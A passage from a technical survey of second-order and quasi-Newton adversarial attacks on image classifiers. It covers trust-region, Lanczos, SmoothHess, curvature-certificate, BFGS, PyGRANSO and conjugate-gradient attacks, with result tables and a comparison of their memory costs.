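On ResNet-50, the trust-region attack took 1.02 seconds per image on one GPU, compared with 27.04 seconds for Carlini-Wagner. The largest speed-up was 37.5 times, on VGG-16. These networks use ReLU, so the speed-up comes entirely from the first-order version of the attack.

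The result may not depend on the trust region either. The abstract reports the 1.02 seconds alongside a perturbation of at most 1.5%, which matches the worst L2 case for the fixed radius, while the adaptive version's worst case was 2.3%. If the time also comes from the fixed-radius version, it is the time taken by plain normalized gradient steps on the logit margin. Much of the gain over Carlini-Wagner would then come from avoiding the search over c, as with DDN. DeepFool was faster than any version of the trust-region attack, though its perturbations were larger.

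### The second-order version

In networks with smooth activations, the margin curves between steps, so the Hessian term matters. Yao and colleagues tested two such networks on CIFAR-10, one fully connected and the other a version of AlexNet. Both used Swish, an activation that resembles ReLU but has no corner.

To find the step, they use the Lanczos algorithm, which needs only Hessian-vector products. It starts with g, scaled to length 1, and builds up a basis for the Krylov subspace by the same steps as SOAE's solver. After k products, H acts within this subspace almost like a k-by-k matrix T, whose entries are zero except on the diagonal and next to it. The attacker then solves

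minimize ‖g‖y₁ + ½ y·Ty subject to ‖y‖ ≤ radius

which has only k unknowns, and combines the basis vectors with weights y to get the step. The solution is −‖g‖(T + λI)⁻¹e₁, where e₁ is a 1 followed by zeros and a one-dimensional search finds λ. One special case needs care. If g has no component along an eigenvector of H, a Krylov subspace that starts from g can't contain that eigenvector, however strong its curvature.

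The comparison fixed the radius at 1 for both versions. The table gives the accuracy that remained after each number of iterations.

| Network and attack | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, first-order | 47.63% | 33.70% | 22.24% | 8.13% | 0.27% |
| Fully connected, second-order | 47.84% | 33.37% | 21.49% | 7.39% | 0.20% |
| AlexNet, first-order | 51.51% | 28.17% | 12.45% | 2.61% | 0.46% |
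| AlexNet, second-order | 50.96% | 26.97% | 10.73% | 1.79% | 0.44% |

The second-order attack did better at every count except the first on the fully connected network, but never by more than 1.8 points. Yao and colleagues don't report its running times or how many Lanczos products each step used. They say only that it takes significantly more computation, because of the quadratic problem, and that this could limit its use. With five products, each taking two to three gradient evaluations, an iteration would take 11 to 16 evaluations, while a first-order iteration takes one.

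On both networks, for every n from 1 to 9, the first-order attack with n + 1 iterations left fewer images correctly classified than the second-order attack with n. The extra iteration also allowed a larger total perturbation, so this doesn't show that the first-order attack would do better at equal distortion. A fairer test would give the first-order attack more, shorter steps with the same total length as the second-order attack's steps. It would still need fewer gradient evaluations than the second-order attack.

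Yao and colleagues say the quadratic problem is hard to solve because it is nonconvex, since H can have negative eigenvalues. With an L2 radius, nonconvexity isn't a serious obstacle, because the formula with λ still gives the global solution. The Hessian-vector products probably take the most computation.

### When the gradient is exactly zero

In the trust-region attack, the gradient g mostly determines the step, and the Hessian H corrects it. If g is zero, the quadratic term alone determines the step. The clearest case is virtual adversarial training, a training method by Miyato and colleagues. According to *Adversarial Transformations for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019), it aims to make a network's outputs smooth around each input, including inputs without labels.

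Without a label, there is no cross-entropy to raise. The method instead looks for the change r that most alters the network's own probabilities, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence

D(r) = Σ pₖ ln(pₖ/qₖ)

where p holds the class probabilities at x and q those at x + r. D is zero at r = 0 and can't be negative, so its gradient there is exactly zero. The first term that matters is ½ r·Hr, where H is now the Hessian of D. *Tangent-Normal Adversarial Regularization for Semi-supervised Learning* (2018) notes that for a small enough L2 budget, finding the best r is therefore an eigenvalue problem. The solution is the eigenvector of H with the largest eigenvalue, scaled to length ε.

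The number of operations in a full eigendecomposition grows with the cube of the number of pixels. *Virtual Adversarial Training* (2017) instead uses power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a random direction d by the Hessian H and rescales the result to length 1. Each multiplication stretches the component along the top eigenvector more than the others, so d turns towards that eigenvector. The gradient of the divergence D is zero at r = 0, so finite differences give Hd as approximately the gradient at a tiny step ξd, divided by ξ. One power-iteration step needs only one gradient evaluation, plus a forward pass to get the clean prediction p.

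Take two pixels and three classes with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Suppose that raising the first pixel by 1 raises the second class's logit by 4, raising the second pixel by 1 raises the third class's logit by 4, and nothing else changes. The Hessian of D is

H = [2.56, −0.32; −0.32, 1.44]

The iteration starts from the direction d = (0.6, 0.8). With ξ = 0.01, the gradient of D at ξd is about (0.0128, 0.0097), and dividing by ξ gives Hd ≈ (1.28, 0.97). The exact product is (1.28, 0.96), and dividing it by its length, 1.6, gives the new direction (0.8, 0.6). This step raises the curvature d·Hd from 1.54 to 1.85. The maximum curvature is 2.65, along the top eigenvector (0.97, −0.26), so one step reaches 70% of the maximum and three steps reach 95%.

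Miyato and colleagues found that one power iteration was enough for good results on their benchmarks. One reason may be that when a single competing class holds nearly all the remaining probability, H has nearly all its curvature in one direction, so multiplying almost any starting vector by H once gives approximately that direction.

### Using the top eigenvector as an attack

The quadratic term is the same for r and −r, so it doesn't determine which sign of this direction to use, but the two signs can have very different effects on the label. In the example, the label changes after the image moves 0.32 along (0.97, −0.26), compared with 1.89 in the opposite direction. An attacker can test both signs or choose the one that raises the cross-entropy of the true class.

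Even with the right sign, the eigenvector does no better here than a first-order attack on the logit margin. The gradient of the margin with the second class reaches the boundary at a distance of 0.31, the shortest possible. The cross-entropy gradient reaches it at 0.35, slightly farther than the eigenvector, and the single power-iteration step, (0.8, 0.6), reaches it at 0.39.

Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues (2018), in *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric*, reached the same kind of attack from information geometry, which measures the distance between two inputs by how much the network's output distribution differs between them. They call it the one-step spectral attack, and its perturbation is the first eigenvector of the Fisher information matrix

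F = Σ pₖ ∇ln pₖ (∇ln pₖ)ᵀ

For a softmax classifier, F equals W(diag(p) − ppᵀ)Wᵀ, the same formula the previous section gave for the cross-entropy Hessian of a ReLU network. F keeps this form with smooth activations, so its eigenvalues are never negative. F is also the Hessian of D at r = 0, so the spectral attack and virtual adversarial training look for the same direction.

Zhao and colleagues also use the eigenvalues to detect adversarial examples, reasoning that a large eigenvalue marks an input where a small change alters the output a lot. They report outperforming other methods in both attack and detection.

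Li, Chen and colleagues published another early second-order attack in 2018, which Qian and colleagues cite as "Second-order adversarial attack and certifiable robustness". The attack in *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training*, from the previous section, relies on a zero gradient and a random direction. If the gradient at x is zero, the gradient at x + v is about Hv for a small random v, where H is the Hessian at x, so moving along that gradient is one step of power iteration. PGD with a small random start and L2 steps also does this on its first step, without explicitly computing second derivatives.

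High confidence alone doesn't justify assuming that g is zero. A very confident network has a tiny cross-entropy gradient, but the curvature of its loss shrinks too. With two classes, a true-class probability of p and a margin gradient of length w, the slope of the loss along the steepest direction is (1 − p)w and the curvature is p(1 − p)w². Over a step of length ε, the factor 1 − p cancels and the quadratic term is ½pwε times the linear one, so confidence alone doesn't make the quadratic term larger than the linear one.

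In a two-class ReLU network, the gradient g can be exactly zero only where the two logits have the same input gradient, and the Hessian H is also zero there. With more classes, g can be zero where H is not, but only if the contributions of the incorrect classes to g cancel exactly.

### Smoothing a ReLU network

A ReLU network's logits have no useful Hessian, so *SmoothHess* uses the Hessian of a smoothed function, the average of f(x + δ) over Gaussian noise δ with variance σ² in each pixel. This function has second derivatives everywhere, and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood they describe.

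Averaging the network's own Hessians over the noise doesn't work, because the average of zeros is zero. The paper extends a result known as Stein's lemma to show that the smoothed Hessian is the average of

δ ∇f(x + δ)ᵀ / σ²

which needs only gradients. Take the function 1 − |t| from the previous section, which bends only at 0. With σ = 1, draw the noise values 0.8 and −0.8. The slopes there are −1 and 1, so both products are −0.8, and so is their average. The exact second derivative of the smoothed function at 0 is −0.798. The method works because it measures how the slope changes across the bend.

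Averaging the same gradients without the factor δ gives SmoothGrad's smoothed gradient. The attack puts the smoothed gradient and Hessian into the quadratic model of the predicted class's probability and minimizes that model exactly within an L2 ball. The table shows the remaining accuracy for several perturbation lengths.

| Direction from | MNIST, 0.5 | MNIST, 0.75 | Fashion-MNIST, 0.5 | CIFAR-10, 0.2 | CIFAR-10, 0.4 | CIFAR-10, 1.0 |
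|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 82.8% | 56.0% | 52.3% | 51.5% | 34.0% | 21.5% |
| SoftPlus gradient | 82.3% | 53.8% | 51.5% | 47.5% | 29.5% | 8.5% |
| SoftPlus gradient and Hessian | 81.8% | 51.5% | 51.0% | 42.0% | 23.5% | 7.5% |
| SmoothGrad | 81.8% | 48.8% | 49.3% | 42.0% | 17.0% | 0.0% |
| SmoothGrad and SmoothHess | 80.3% | 48.0% | 46.8% | 38.5% | 15.0% | 4.5% |
| Random direction | 99.5% | 99.0% | 98.0% | 99.5% | 98.5% | 96.5% |

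The SoftPlus rows show results for an older fix, which replaces every ReLU in the network with a smooth approximation before differentiating. Smoothing the output instead gave stronger attacks.

Adding the smoothed Hessian strengthened the attack in most cases, but smoothing the gradient helped more. On CIFAR-10 at a perturbation length of 0.2, SmoothGrad lowered accuracy by 9.5 points compared with the plain gradient, and SmoothHess lowered it by another 3.5. At a length of 1.0, adding the Hessian weakened the attack, perhaps because a quadratic model fits poorly over such a large region. The gains are also uncertain because the test sets seem small. The results change in steps of about 0.25 points on MNIST and 0.5 on CIFAR-10, which suggests about 400 and 200 test images, so the 3.5-point gain on CIFAR-10 would be about seven images.

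All of these attacks take one step, but the smoothed ones compute a gradient for every noise sample. PGD could use the same number of gradient evaluations to take many steps, and the table doesn't include that comparison. For a given accuracy, the paper's error bound calls for a number of samples roughly proportional to the number of pixels. Storing the estimate as a full matrix would also take about 10¹⁰ entries at ImageNet size. The paper suggests a power method that estimates only the top eigenvectors. This would suit the estimator well, because each sample contributes a matrix of rank at most two, and multiplying it by a vector doesn't require storing the full matrix.

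### One curvature bound for an attack and a certificate

A robustness certificate gives a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, and an attack gives an upper bound. *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (Singla and Feizi, 2020) derives both a certificate and an attack from a limit on how sharply the margin can curve.

Let f be the margin between the true class and a rival, and let m be a number that no eigenvalue of f's Hessian falls below, at any input. For the networks in question m is negative. Consider the problem

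minimize f(x) + (η/2)‖x − x₀‖²

where x₀ is the original image. This is the 2013 penalty method, with the margin in place of the cross-entropy and c = η/2. The penalty adds η to every eigenvalue of the Hessian, so the objective is convex whenever η is at least −m. Gradient descent then finds its global minimum. As η decreases towards −m, the minimizer moves away from x₀ and its margin falls.

The attack searches for the η for which the minimizer of the penalized objective lies exactly a distance ρ from x₀, where ρ is the L2 budget. This minimizer provably gives the worst-case perturbation, because any point in the ball with a lower margin would also have a lower penalized objective than the minimizer, which is impossible.

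The certificate is found by searching for the η whose minimizer has a margin of zero. That minimizer is provably the closest point on the boundary with the rival class, so no smaller change can reach that class. An attack with ρ set to the minimizer's distance from the input returns the same point.

If η reaches −m before the minimizer reaches the decision boundary, the certificate is still valid but smaller than the true distance to the boundary, and the attack loses its guarantee. For example, if an image has a single pixel t and the margin is 2 − t − t², then starting from t = 0, the label changes at t = 1. The curvature is −2 everywhere. With m = −2, the minimizer is at t = 1/(η − 2), which reaches the boundary at η = 3, so the certificate and the attack both give 1. If the known bound is only m = −5, the search must keep η at 5 or more, so the minimizer never gets past t = 0.33. The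 certificate shrinks to 0.33, and an attack with a budget of 1 also stops there without changing the label, even though moving to t = 1 would change it.

The solver never computes a Hessian. Each update is

x ← x − (g + η(x − x₀))/(K + η)

where g is the gradient of f, and K is a bound on the absolute curvature that sets the step size. Singla and Feizi allow up to 30 values of η with 20 updates each, or 600 gradient evaluations.

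The method depends on how tight the bound is. For a two-layer network, the bound comes from the weights and the largest and smallest second derivatives of the activation function. For deeper networks, it comes from multiplying the norms of the weight matrices, which makes it much looser. Adding a penalty on the bound to the training loss tightens it.

The table shows how often the solution was provably exact on MNIST for fully connected sigmoid networks with 1,024 units per layer. The attack column uses ρ = 0.5 and counts provably worst-case perturbations whether or not they changed the label.

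| Layers | Curvature penalty in training | Test accuracy | Attack exact | Certificate exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 98.77% | 5.05% | 2.24% |
| 2 | Yes | 98.30% | 100% | 44.17% |
| 3 | No | 98.52% | 0% | 0.12% |
| 3 | Yes | 97.60% | 100% | 22.59% |
| 4 | No | 98.22% | 0% | 0.01% |
| 4 | Yes | 95.24% | 100% | 19.53% |

For ordinary networks, the attack and certificate almost never coincide. With the penalty, the attack provably finds the closest adversarial example for 20% to 44% of images, but the four-layer network's accuracy drops by three percentage points.

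With ordinary training, the average certified distance also fell with depth, from 0.485 for two layers to 0.069 for three and 0.0045 for four. CROWN, an existing certificate based on bounds on the slope, gave 0.195 for the four-layer network. With a mild curvature penalty, the four-layer distance rose to 1.05, compared with 0.41 for CROWN. The experiments certify only against the class with the second-largest logit, so a certificate against every wrong label would have to take the smallest distance over all wrong classes.

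The method needs a smooth activation function because a ReLU network's slope jumps where units switch, and no finite curvature bound holds across the jump. Singla and Feizi developed a separate certificate for two-layer ReLU networks. Their main experiments use small fully connected networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and they leave scaling up the method for future work.

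## Which quasi-Newton attacks came after 2013?

Several attacks since 2013 reuse past gradients, as L-BFGS does, instead of computing Hessian-vector products. Two keep a BFGS matrix. One manages this by changing only a few pixels, and the other does it inside a general solver for constrained problems. Methods that need less computation keep only the previous search direction or the typical size of each pixel's past gradients, so they retain much less information about curvature.

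### BFGS on a few pixels

A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 values, and Zhang and colleagues say its full Hessian would take 144 gigabytes of memory. Their LP-BFGS attack changes only K of those values. K ranged from 20 to 1,000 in their tests, so the BFGS matrix had at most a million entries. This suits an L0 budget, which limits how many values change but not how far each one moves.

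The attack uses Integrated Gradients to score how much each pixel value contributes to the network's prediction of the true label, then keeps the K values with the highest scores and doesn't revise the choice later. Each score is the difference between the pixel's value and its value in a baseline image, multiplied by the average derivative of the network's output along the straight line between the baseline and the input image.

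LP-BFGS then minimizes the length of the change plus c times a loss on the label. It enforces the box constraint with Carlini and Wagner's tanh substitution. BFGS starts from the identity matrix, applies the update given earlier for M, and picks each step length to satisfy the Wolfe conditions. Zhang and colleagues fix c at 1,000 instead of searching over it, and they allow 200 iterations.

They argue that the full matrix gives a more accurate picture of the loss than L-BFGS. This is true only if L-BFGS discards pairs, because with the same starting matrix and all 200 pairs in memory, it takes the same steps as BFGS. Storing those pairs for the whole image would take about 0.3 gigabytes, so memory was not a reason to restrict the attack to a few pixels.

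The experiments come close to comparing BFGS and Adam on the same loss, which the older papers did not do. Zhang and colleagues also ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on the chosen pixels, with the same c and 200 iterations of Adam. The table gives the success rate on a ResNet-34 trained on ImageNet and the average L2 length of the change.

| Values changed | BFGS, margin loss | Adam, margin loss | BFGS, cross-entropy |
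|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 22.63%, 1.34 | 22.32%, 0.93 | 24.46%, 2.68 |
| 100 | 44.55%, 1.83 | 47.93%, 1.25 | 52.23%, 4.21 |
| 400 | 76.26%, 2.59 | 85.06%, 1.77 | 89.31%, 8.38 |
| 1,000 | 83.87%, 2.69 | 96.17%, 1.86 | 97.60%, 12.75 |

With the margin loss, Adam usually did better than BFGS. Across four networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, BFGS had the higher success rate in only 7 of 22 settings, and its changes to the images were at least 30% longer in all of them. Its best result was on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-20 with 20 values, where it succeeded on 59.58% of images and Adam on 55.46%.

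Zhang and colleagues claim a prominent advantage on ImageNet, but it comes from the cross-entropy version of their attack. The margin loss is zero once the label changes, while their cross-entropy loss keeps rewarding larger changes, so the cross-entropy runs used far more of the pixels' range. An L0 attack allows this because it limits only how many pixels change. But they didn't run Adam with cross-entropy, so the loss alone might explain the gain.

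BFGS also took longer. With 1,000 values, the cross-entropy version took 5.55 milliseconds per image, compared with 1.34 for Adam. The trial steps in the line search probably account for much of the extra time, but the paper doesn't count them.

The choice of pixels mattered more than the optimizer. When limited to 400 values, BFGS with cross-entropy succeeded on 89.31% of images if it used the highest-scoring values, 63.81% if it used random ones and 39.37% if it used the lowest-scoring ones. Adam's rates were 85.06%, 60.66% and 37.80%.

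### BFGS with constraints

LP-BFGS still turns the label condition into a penalty, whereas sequential quadratic programming (SQP) handles constraints directly. At each step, SQP builds a quadratic model of the objective, replaces each constraint with a linear approximation, and solves the resulting small problem to get the next step. *Foolbox* included an early SQP attack in 2017, which minimized the squared length of the change while requiring the loss to reach a set value, so it didn't need to search over the penalty weight c.

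The main later work uses PyGRANSO, a solver that combines SQP with BFGS. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *Optimization for Robustness Evaluation beyond ℓₚ Metrics*, first applied it to attacks, and Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, tested it more fully. The solver minimizes

μf(x) + v(x)

where f is the objective, v is the total amount by which x violates the constraints, and μ sets the weight between them. To maximize a loss, f is minus the loss. Each iteration works as follows:

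1. Compute the direction d = −M(μ∇f + Σ λᵢ∇cᵢ), where M is the BFGS estimate of the inverse Hessian and cᵢ is the i-th constraint. A small quadratic problem gives the weights λᵢ, which lie between 0 and 1.
2. Check how much d would reduce the violation according to the linear approximations. If the reduction is too small, lower μ and recompute d.
3. Choose a step length that satisfies the Wolfe conditions for μf + v.
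4. Update M from the change in the gradient of μf + v.

PyGRANSO only needs the functions to be differentiable almost everywhere, which covers ReLU units, the logit margin and the L∞ norm. BFGS can cope with a kink because it treats the kink as very strong curvature. For example, if a step on f(t) = |t| goes from −0.01 to 0.01, the slope changes by 2 over a distance of 0.02. The estimated curvature is therefore 100, and the next step of 1/100 lands on the minimum at 0.

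The usual stopping test fails at such a minimum because the slope stays at −1 or 1 however close t gets to 0. PyGRANSO instead checks whether some weighted combination of recent gradients is nearly zero. Here, equal weights on −1 and 1 give exactly zero. The user can therefore see whether the solver has converged, while PGD stops after a preset number of steps.

The quadratic problem in step 1 has one unknown per constraint, and the box alone gives a CIFAR-10 image 6,144 constraints, an upper and a lower bound for each value. Liang and colleagues combine them into one constraint by taking the Euclidean length of all the violations. If one pixel is at 1.03, another is at −0.04 and the rest are valid, the combined violation is 0.05. They treat an L∞ budget the same way, as a limit on each pixel, because the gradient of the L∞ norm is non-zero only at the pixel with the largest change and would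 give BFGS very little information.

The line search removes the need to tune a step size, and *NCVX* (2022), a paper on the solver, describes the tuning needed for robustness evaluation as minimal. Users still have to choose some settings. A loss that can grow indefinitely may outweigh the constraints, so Liang and colleagues cap the margin loss at 0.01 and the cross-entropy at ln 10 for ten classes. They also run the solver briefly from 10 random starting points, then continue from the best one for up to 400 iterations.

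They compared PyGRANSO with two attacks from AutoAttack. Auto-PGD is PGD with momentum and a step size that halves when progress stalls, and Square Attack is a random search that uses no gradients. The table gives robust accuracy. Under "Both", an image counts as fooled if the attack succeeded with either cross-entropy or the margin loss.

| Dataset and budget | No attack | Auto-PGD, both | PyGRANSO, cross-entropy | PyGRANSO, both | Square | Auto-PGD and PyGRANSO combined |
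|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L1, 12 | 73.29% | 0.00% | 17.93% | 0.01% | 2.28% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 94.61% | 80.92% | 81.99% | 80.87% | 87.9% | 80.77% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞, 0.03 | 90.81% | 67.33% | 88.71% | 68.17% | 71.6% | 67.26% |
| ImageNet-100, L2, 4.7 | 75.04% | 40.86% | 42.50% | 40.60% | 63.1% | 40.46% |
| ImageNet-100, L∞, 0.016 | 75.04% | 45.20% | 73.92% | 47.72% | 59.9% | 45.12% |

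PyGRANSO was slightly stronger than Auto-PGD for the L2 budgets and weaker for L∞, where its cross-entropy version barely worked. Liang and colleagues think the growing cross-entropy gradient upset the balance between the loss and the constraints. PyGRANSO's L2 lead on CIFAR-10 was only 0.05 points. In the paper's timing tests, the solver accepted constraint violations of up to 0.01, or 2% of the CIFAR-10 L2 budget. If the accuracy tests used the same tolerance, that could account for the lead.

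PyGRANSO was also about ten times slower than Auto-PGD on this problem. It did better at finding the smallest change that alters the label. For that task, Liang and colleagues compared it with FAB, the AutoAttack component that, like DeepFool, repeatedly linearizes the decision boundary. On 88 CIFAR-10 images, the average L1 distance was 12.02 for PyGRANSO against 13.92 for FAB, the average L2 distance was 1.00 against 1.02, and the L∞ distances were equal. PyGRANSO was faster than FAB on average in every case except L∞ on CIFAR-10.

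PyGRANSO's clearest advantage is for distances that have no simple projection, where ordinary PGD can't be used. One is the perceptual distance, which compares a network's internal activations for two images. On the ImageNet-100 validation set, PyGRANSO with the margin loss fooled the network on every image without exceeding the perceptual budget. The best existing attack, which uses a penalty, succeeded on 97.0% of images, and a projection-based attack succeeded on 38.5%.

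The stopping test doesn't guarantee a good solution, though. Liang and colleagues found the smallest adversarial changes for 60 images under an L1.5 distance, then asked the same solver to maximize the loss with a budget 1.2 times the size of each change. An adversarial example existed within every budget, but the solver failed to find one for 13% of the images.

### Conjugate gradients

The conjugate gradient method keeps the previous search direction instead of a matrix. Besides solving linear systems, it can optimize a nonlinear function directly. Yamamura, Sato and colleagues (2022), in *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method*, used it this way in their Auto Conjugate Gradient attack, ACG, which computes

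pₜ = gₜ + βₜpₜ₋₁, with βₜ = −(gₜ·q)/(pₜ₋₁·q)

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(pₜ))

where pₜ is the search direction, q = gₜ − gₜ₋₁ is the latest change in the gradient, and Π is the projection used in PGD. If the denominator is zero, the attack sets β to 0, which gives an ordinary PGD step.

The formula for β makes pₜ perpendicular to q. On a quadratic loss, q is H times the last move, so a step along pₜ doesn't change the slope along that move. This property, called conjugacy, lets the method minimize a strictly convex quadratic in n variables in at most n steps if every line search is exact. With an exact line search, pₜ is also the direction BFGS would give if it restarted from the identity at every step and used only the newest pair.

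Most of this doesn't apply to ACG. It has no line search, and it moves along sign(pₜ), which generally isn't perpendicular to q. Yamamura and colleagues used Auto-PGD's step-size rule instead because the extra forward passes in a line search take too long. The step size starts at 2ε. At set checkpoints, the attack halves it if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if neither the step size nor the best loss has changed since the previous checkpoint.

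Suppose the gradient for two pixels is (1, 1), so ACG's first step moves both to the top of their allowed range. If the new gradient is (0.2, 0.9), PGD would push both pixels further up, and the projection would return them to the top of the range. For ACG, β is −0.28 and the direction is (−0.08, 0.62), so the first pixel moves down. With a step of 2ε, it moves all the way to the bottom of its range.

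Yamamura and colleagues compared ACG and Auto-PGD on 64 networks from RobustBench, a public collection of networks trained to resist attacks. Both attacks used the margin loss, an L∞ budget and 100 iterations per run. The table gives success rates for four of the networks. Images that a network already misclassifies count as successes.

| Network | Auto-PGD, 1 run | ACG, 1 run | Auto-PGD, 5 runs | ACG, 5 runs |
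|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-4, CIFAR-10 | 48.73% | 53.40% | 49.67% | 55.77% |
| WideResNet-28-10 (Carmon et al.), CIFAR-10 | 39.38% | 39.68% | 39.59% | 40.03% |
| WideResNet-34-10 (Addepalli et al.), CIFAR-100 | 68.53% | 68.12% | 68.74% | 68.52% |
| WideResNet-50-2, ImageNet | 58.88% | 59.36% | 58.96% | 59.92% |

With five runs each, ACG beat Auto-PGD on 63 of the 64 networks. Its lead was 6.1 points on the WideResNet-28-4 and between 0.14 and 1.18 points on the other 62. A single run of ACG matched or beat five runs of Auto-PGD on about three quarters of the networks, with a fifth of the gradient evaluations. The two attacks take nearly the same time per iteration.

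The paper introduces conjugate gradients as a remedy for ill-conditioned problems, like the narrow valley in the first section, but its experiments suggest that ACG outperforms Auto-PGD because it finds other classes to target. The margin loss depends on the runner-up, the wrong class with the largest logit. On CIFAR-10, the runner-up changed at least once during the search for 42.47% of images under ACG and 1.36% under Auto-PGD. Among the images where only ACG succeeded, the two searches ended with different runner-up classes 96.14% of the time.

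Yamamura and colleagues also switched methods partway through the attack on the WideResNet-28-4. When they used conjugate directions only while the step size was 2ε and gradient directions afterwards, the attack succeeded on 55.77% of images, the same rate as ACG. The opposite order succeeded on 50.85%, close to Auto-PGD's 49.67%. Nearly all of ACG's gain over Auto-PGD therefore came while each step could move a pixel across its whole allowed range, when a local estimate of curvature should be least accurate.

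Negative values of β, which can reverse a pixel's earlier move, were also important. Many implementations of conjugate gradients replace a negative β with 0, partly because convergence proofs often assume β isn't negative. When Yamamura and colleagues did the same on three networks, 30% to 41% of the steps became plain gradient steps. The success rate on the WideResNet-28-4 fell to 50.68%, and on the other two networks it was slightly below Auto-PGD's.

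The same group tried to increase the diversity further in *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (Yamamura, Oe and colleagues, 2024). They found that the average size of β reached about 500 in some iterations. When β is that large, the new direction is almost a multiple of the old one, so the signs hardly change and the search repeats itself. Their attack, ReACG, detects this by comparing β with the average ratio of the gradient to the previous direction. It then recomputes β from gradients scaled to length 1 and uses the new value if it is smaller.

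ReACG also first considers halving the step size later than ACG does, at iteration 43 of 100 instead of 22. This schedule came from an automated search on five CIFAR-10 networks. On ten ImageNet networks, ReACG left robust accuracy 0.10 to 0.44 points lower than ACG did, which means 5 to 22 more of the 5,000 test images were misclassified. But on one CIFAR-10 defence that combines two networks, ReACG was weaker than Auto-PGD with the margin loss, leaving 70.10% accuracy compared with 69.42%.

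### Scaling each pixel separately

Adam, the optimizer in the Carlini-Wagner attack, sets each pixel's step size from that pixel's past gradients. This looks like a diagonal version of the Newton step that needs less computation. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (Tao, Long and colleagues, 2025) describes AdaGrad, an older relative of Adam, as a second-order technique that approximates the Hessian with a diagonal matrix.

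They start from the sign step in PGD. For each pixel i,

sign(gᵢ) = gᵢ / √(gᵢ²)

so PGD already divides each gradient by a measure of its size, taken from the current step alone. AdaGrad replaces gᵢ² with vᵢ, the average of the squared gradients so far, and gradually shortens the steps. A pixel whose gradient is smaller than usual then moves less than it would with PGD.

The quantity vᵢ isn't an estimate of curvature. Suppose one pixel's slope falls from 4 to 1 after a step, and another's rises from 1 to 4. Both have vᵢ = 8.5, although the loss curves downwards along the first pixel and upwards along the second. A quasi-Newton method estimates curvature by dividing the change in slope by the distance moved, while AdaGrad uses neither quantity. A diagonal matrix also can't represent interactions between pixels.

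The diagonal of the Hessian H can be proportional to the squared gradient for a confident ReLU classifier with many equally likely rivals, because H is then approximately ggᵀ/(1 − p). Even then, dividing by the diagonal gives less weight to pixels with strong upward curvature, the same drawback as the reversed Newton step. The scaling still helps because an L∞ budget lets every pixel move equally far, so the attack should largely ignore differences in gradient size.

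Tao and colleagues apply the idea to attacks with momentum, which replace the current gradient with a decaying sum of past ones. The standard example, MI-FGSM, moves along the sign of that sum. Their version, AdaMI, divides the sum by the square root of a running average of its squares, whereas Adam averages squared gradients. If the running average includes only the latest square, AdaMI reduces to MI-FGSM.

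The table shows how well adversarial examples transfer between networks. Each attack used a ResNet-34 to make examples from 1,000 ImageNet images, with an L∞ budget of 8/255 and 10 steps. I-FGSM is PGD without the random start, and NCS is a recent momentum attack designed for transfer.

| Attack | ResNet-34 (the source) | Inception-v3 | DenseNet-121 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 99.6% | 20.6% | 24.9% | 13.5% |
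| AdaGrad | 99.8% | 21.4% | 28.4% | 14.4% |
| MI-FGSM | 100.0% | 36.8% | 47.2% | 26.0% |
| AdaMI | 100.0% | 38.4% | 51.5% | 28.0% |
| NCS | 100.0% | 62.8% | 80.2% | 49.5% |
| NCS with AdaMI's scaling | 100.0% | 64.5% | 83.2% | 52.2% |

The scaling improved transfer by about 1 to 4 points, much less than momentum did. It added little time: on the same batch, AdaMI took 23.8 seconds and MI-FGSM took 20.9.

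Tao and colleagues also prove that AdaMI converges to the highest loss within the budget if the loss is concave, meaning that it never curves upwards. Their attacks mostly maximize the cross-entropy of ReLU networks, which never curves downwards except where units switch, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. Their experiments don't show whether the scaling strengthens white-box attacks, because even I-FGSM fooled the undefended ResNet-34 on 99.6% of images.

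## What does curvature cost at image size?

AdaGrad and AdaMI keep one extra number per pixel value. A full Hessian has one entry for every pair of pixel values, so its size grows with the square of the number of values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so its Hessian has about 9.4 million entries and takes 38 MB as 32-bit numbers. A 224-by-224 colour image has 150,528 values, and its Hessian takes 91 GB. Storing only half of the symmetric matrix would halve the memory.

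L-BFGS with ten stored pairs keeps only 20 vectors the size of the image. The table compares this with the Hessian and with the basis vectors that SOAE's solver builds up at its recommended settings.

| Stored | CIFAR-10 image | Batch of 256 | 224×224 image | Batch of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Hessian | 38 MB | 9.7 GB | 91 GB | 23 TB |
| L-BFGS, ten pairs | 0.25 MB | 63 MB | 12 MB | 3.1 GB |
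| SOAE's basis | 0.8–1.4 MB | 200–370 MB | 450–800 MB | 115–204 GB |

At ImageNet size, the full Hessian doesn't fit in memory, but the vectors L-BFGS stores do. Backpropagation already stores the output of every layer, and the first convolution of a ResNet-50 outputs 802,816 values per image, so ten L-BFGS pairs take less space than four such layers. Qian and colleagues write that SOAE has no extra storage requirement because it never forms the Hessian. But its GMRES solver has to keep every basis vector, because it makes each new one perpendicular to all the earlier ones. On large images, storing these vectors would limit the batch size long before L-BFGS did.

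According to *Second-order optimization with lazy Hessians* (2022), computing the Hessian takes one Hessian-vector product per variable, or one more gradient than the number of variables if the products come from finite differences. With finite differences, that is 3,073 gradient evaluations for a CIFAR-10 image and 150,529 for an ImageNet image, compared with 20 for a 20-step PGD run.

For ReLU classifiers, an attacker can build the cross-entropy Hessian from just the class probabilities and W, the matrix of logit gradients. Computing W takes one forward pass, plus one backward pass per class. With ten classes, this is equivalent to about 5.5 gradient evaluations, and W occupies 123 kB. With 1,000 classes, it is equivalent to about 500, and W occupies 600 MB. The exact Hessian is therefore practical on CIFAR-10, although it omits the curvature where ReLU units switch on or off.

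### Two ways to compute a Hessian-vector product

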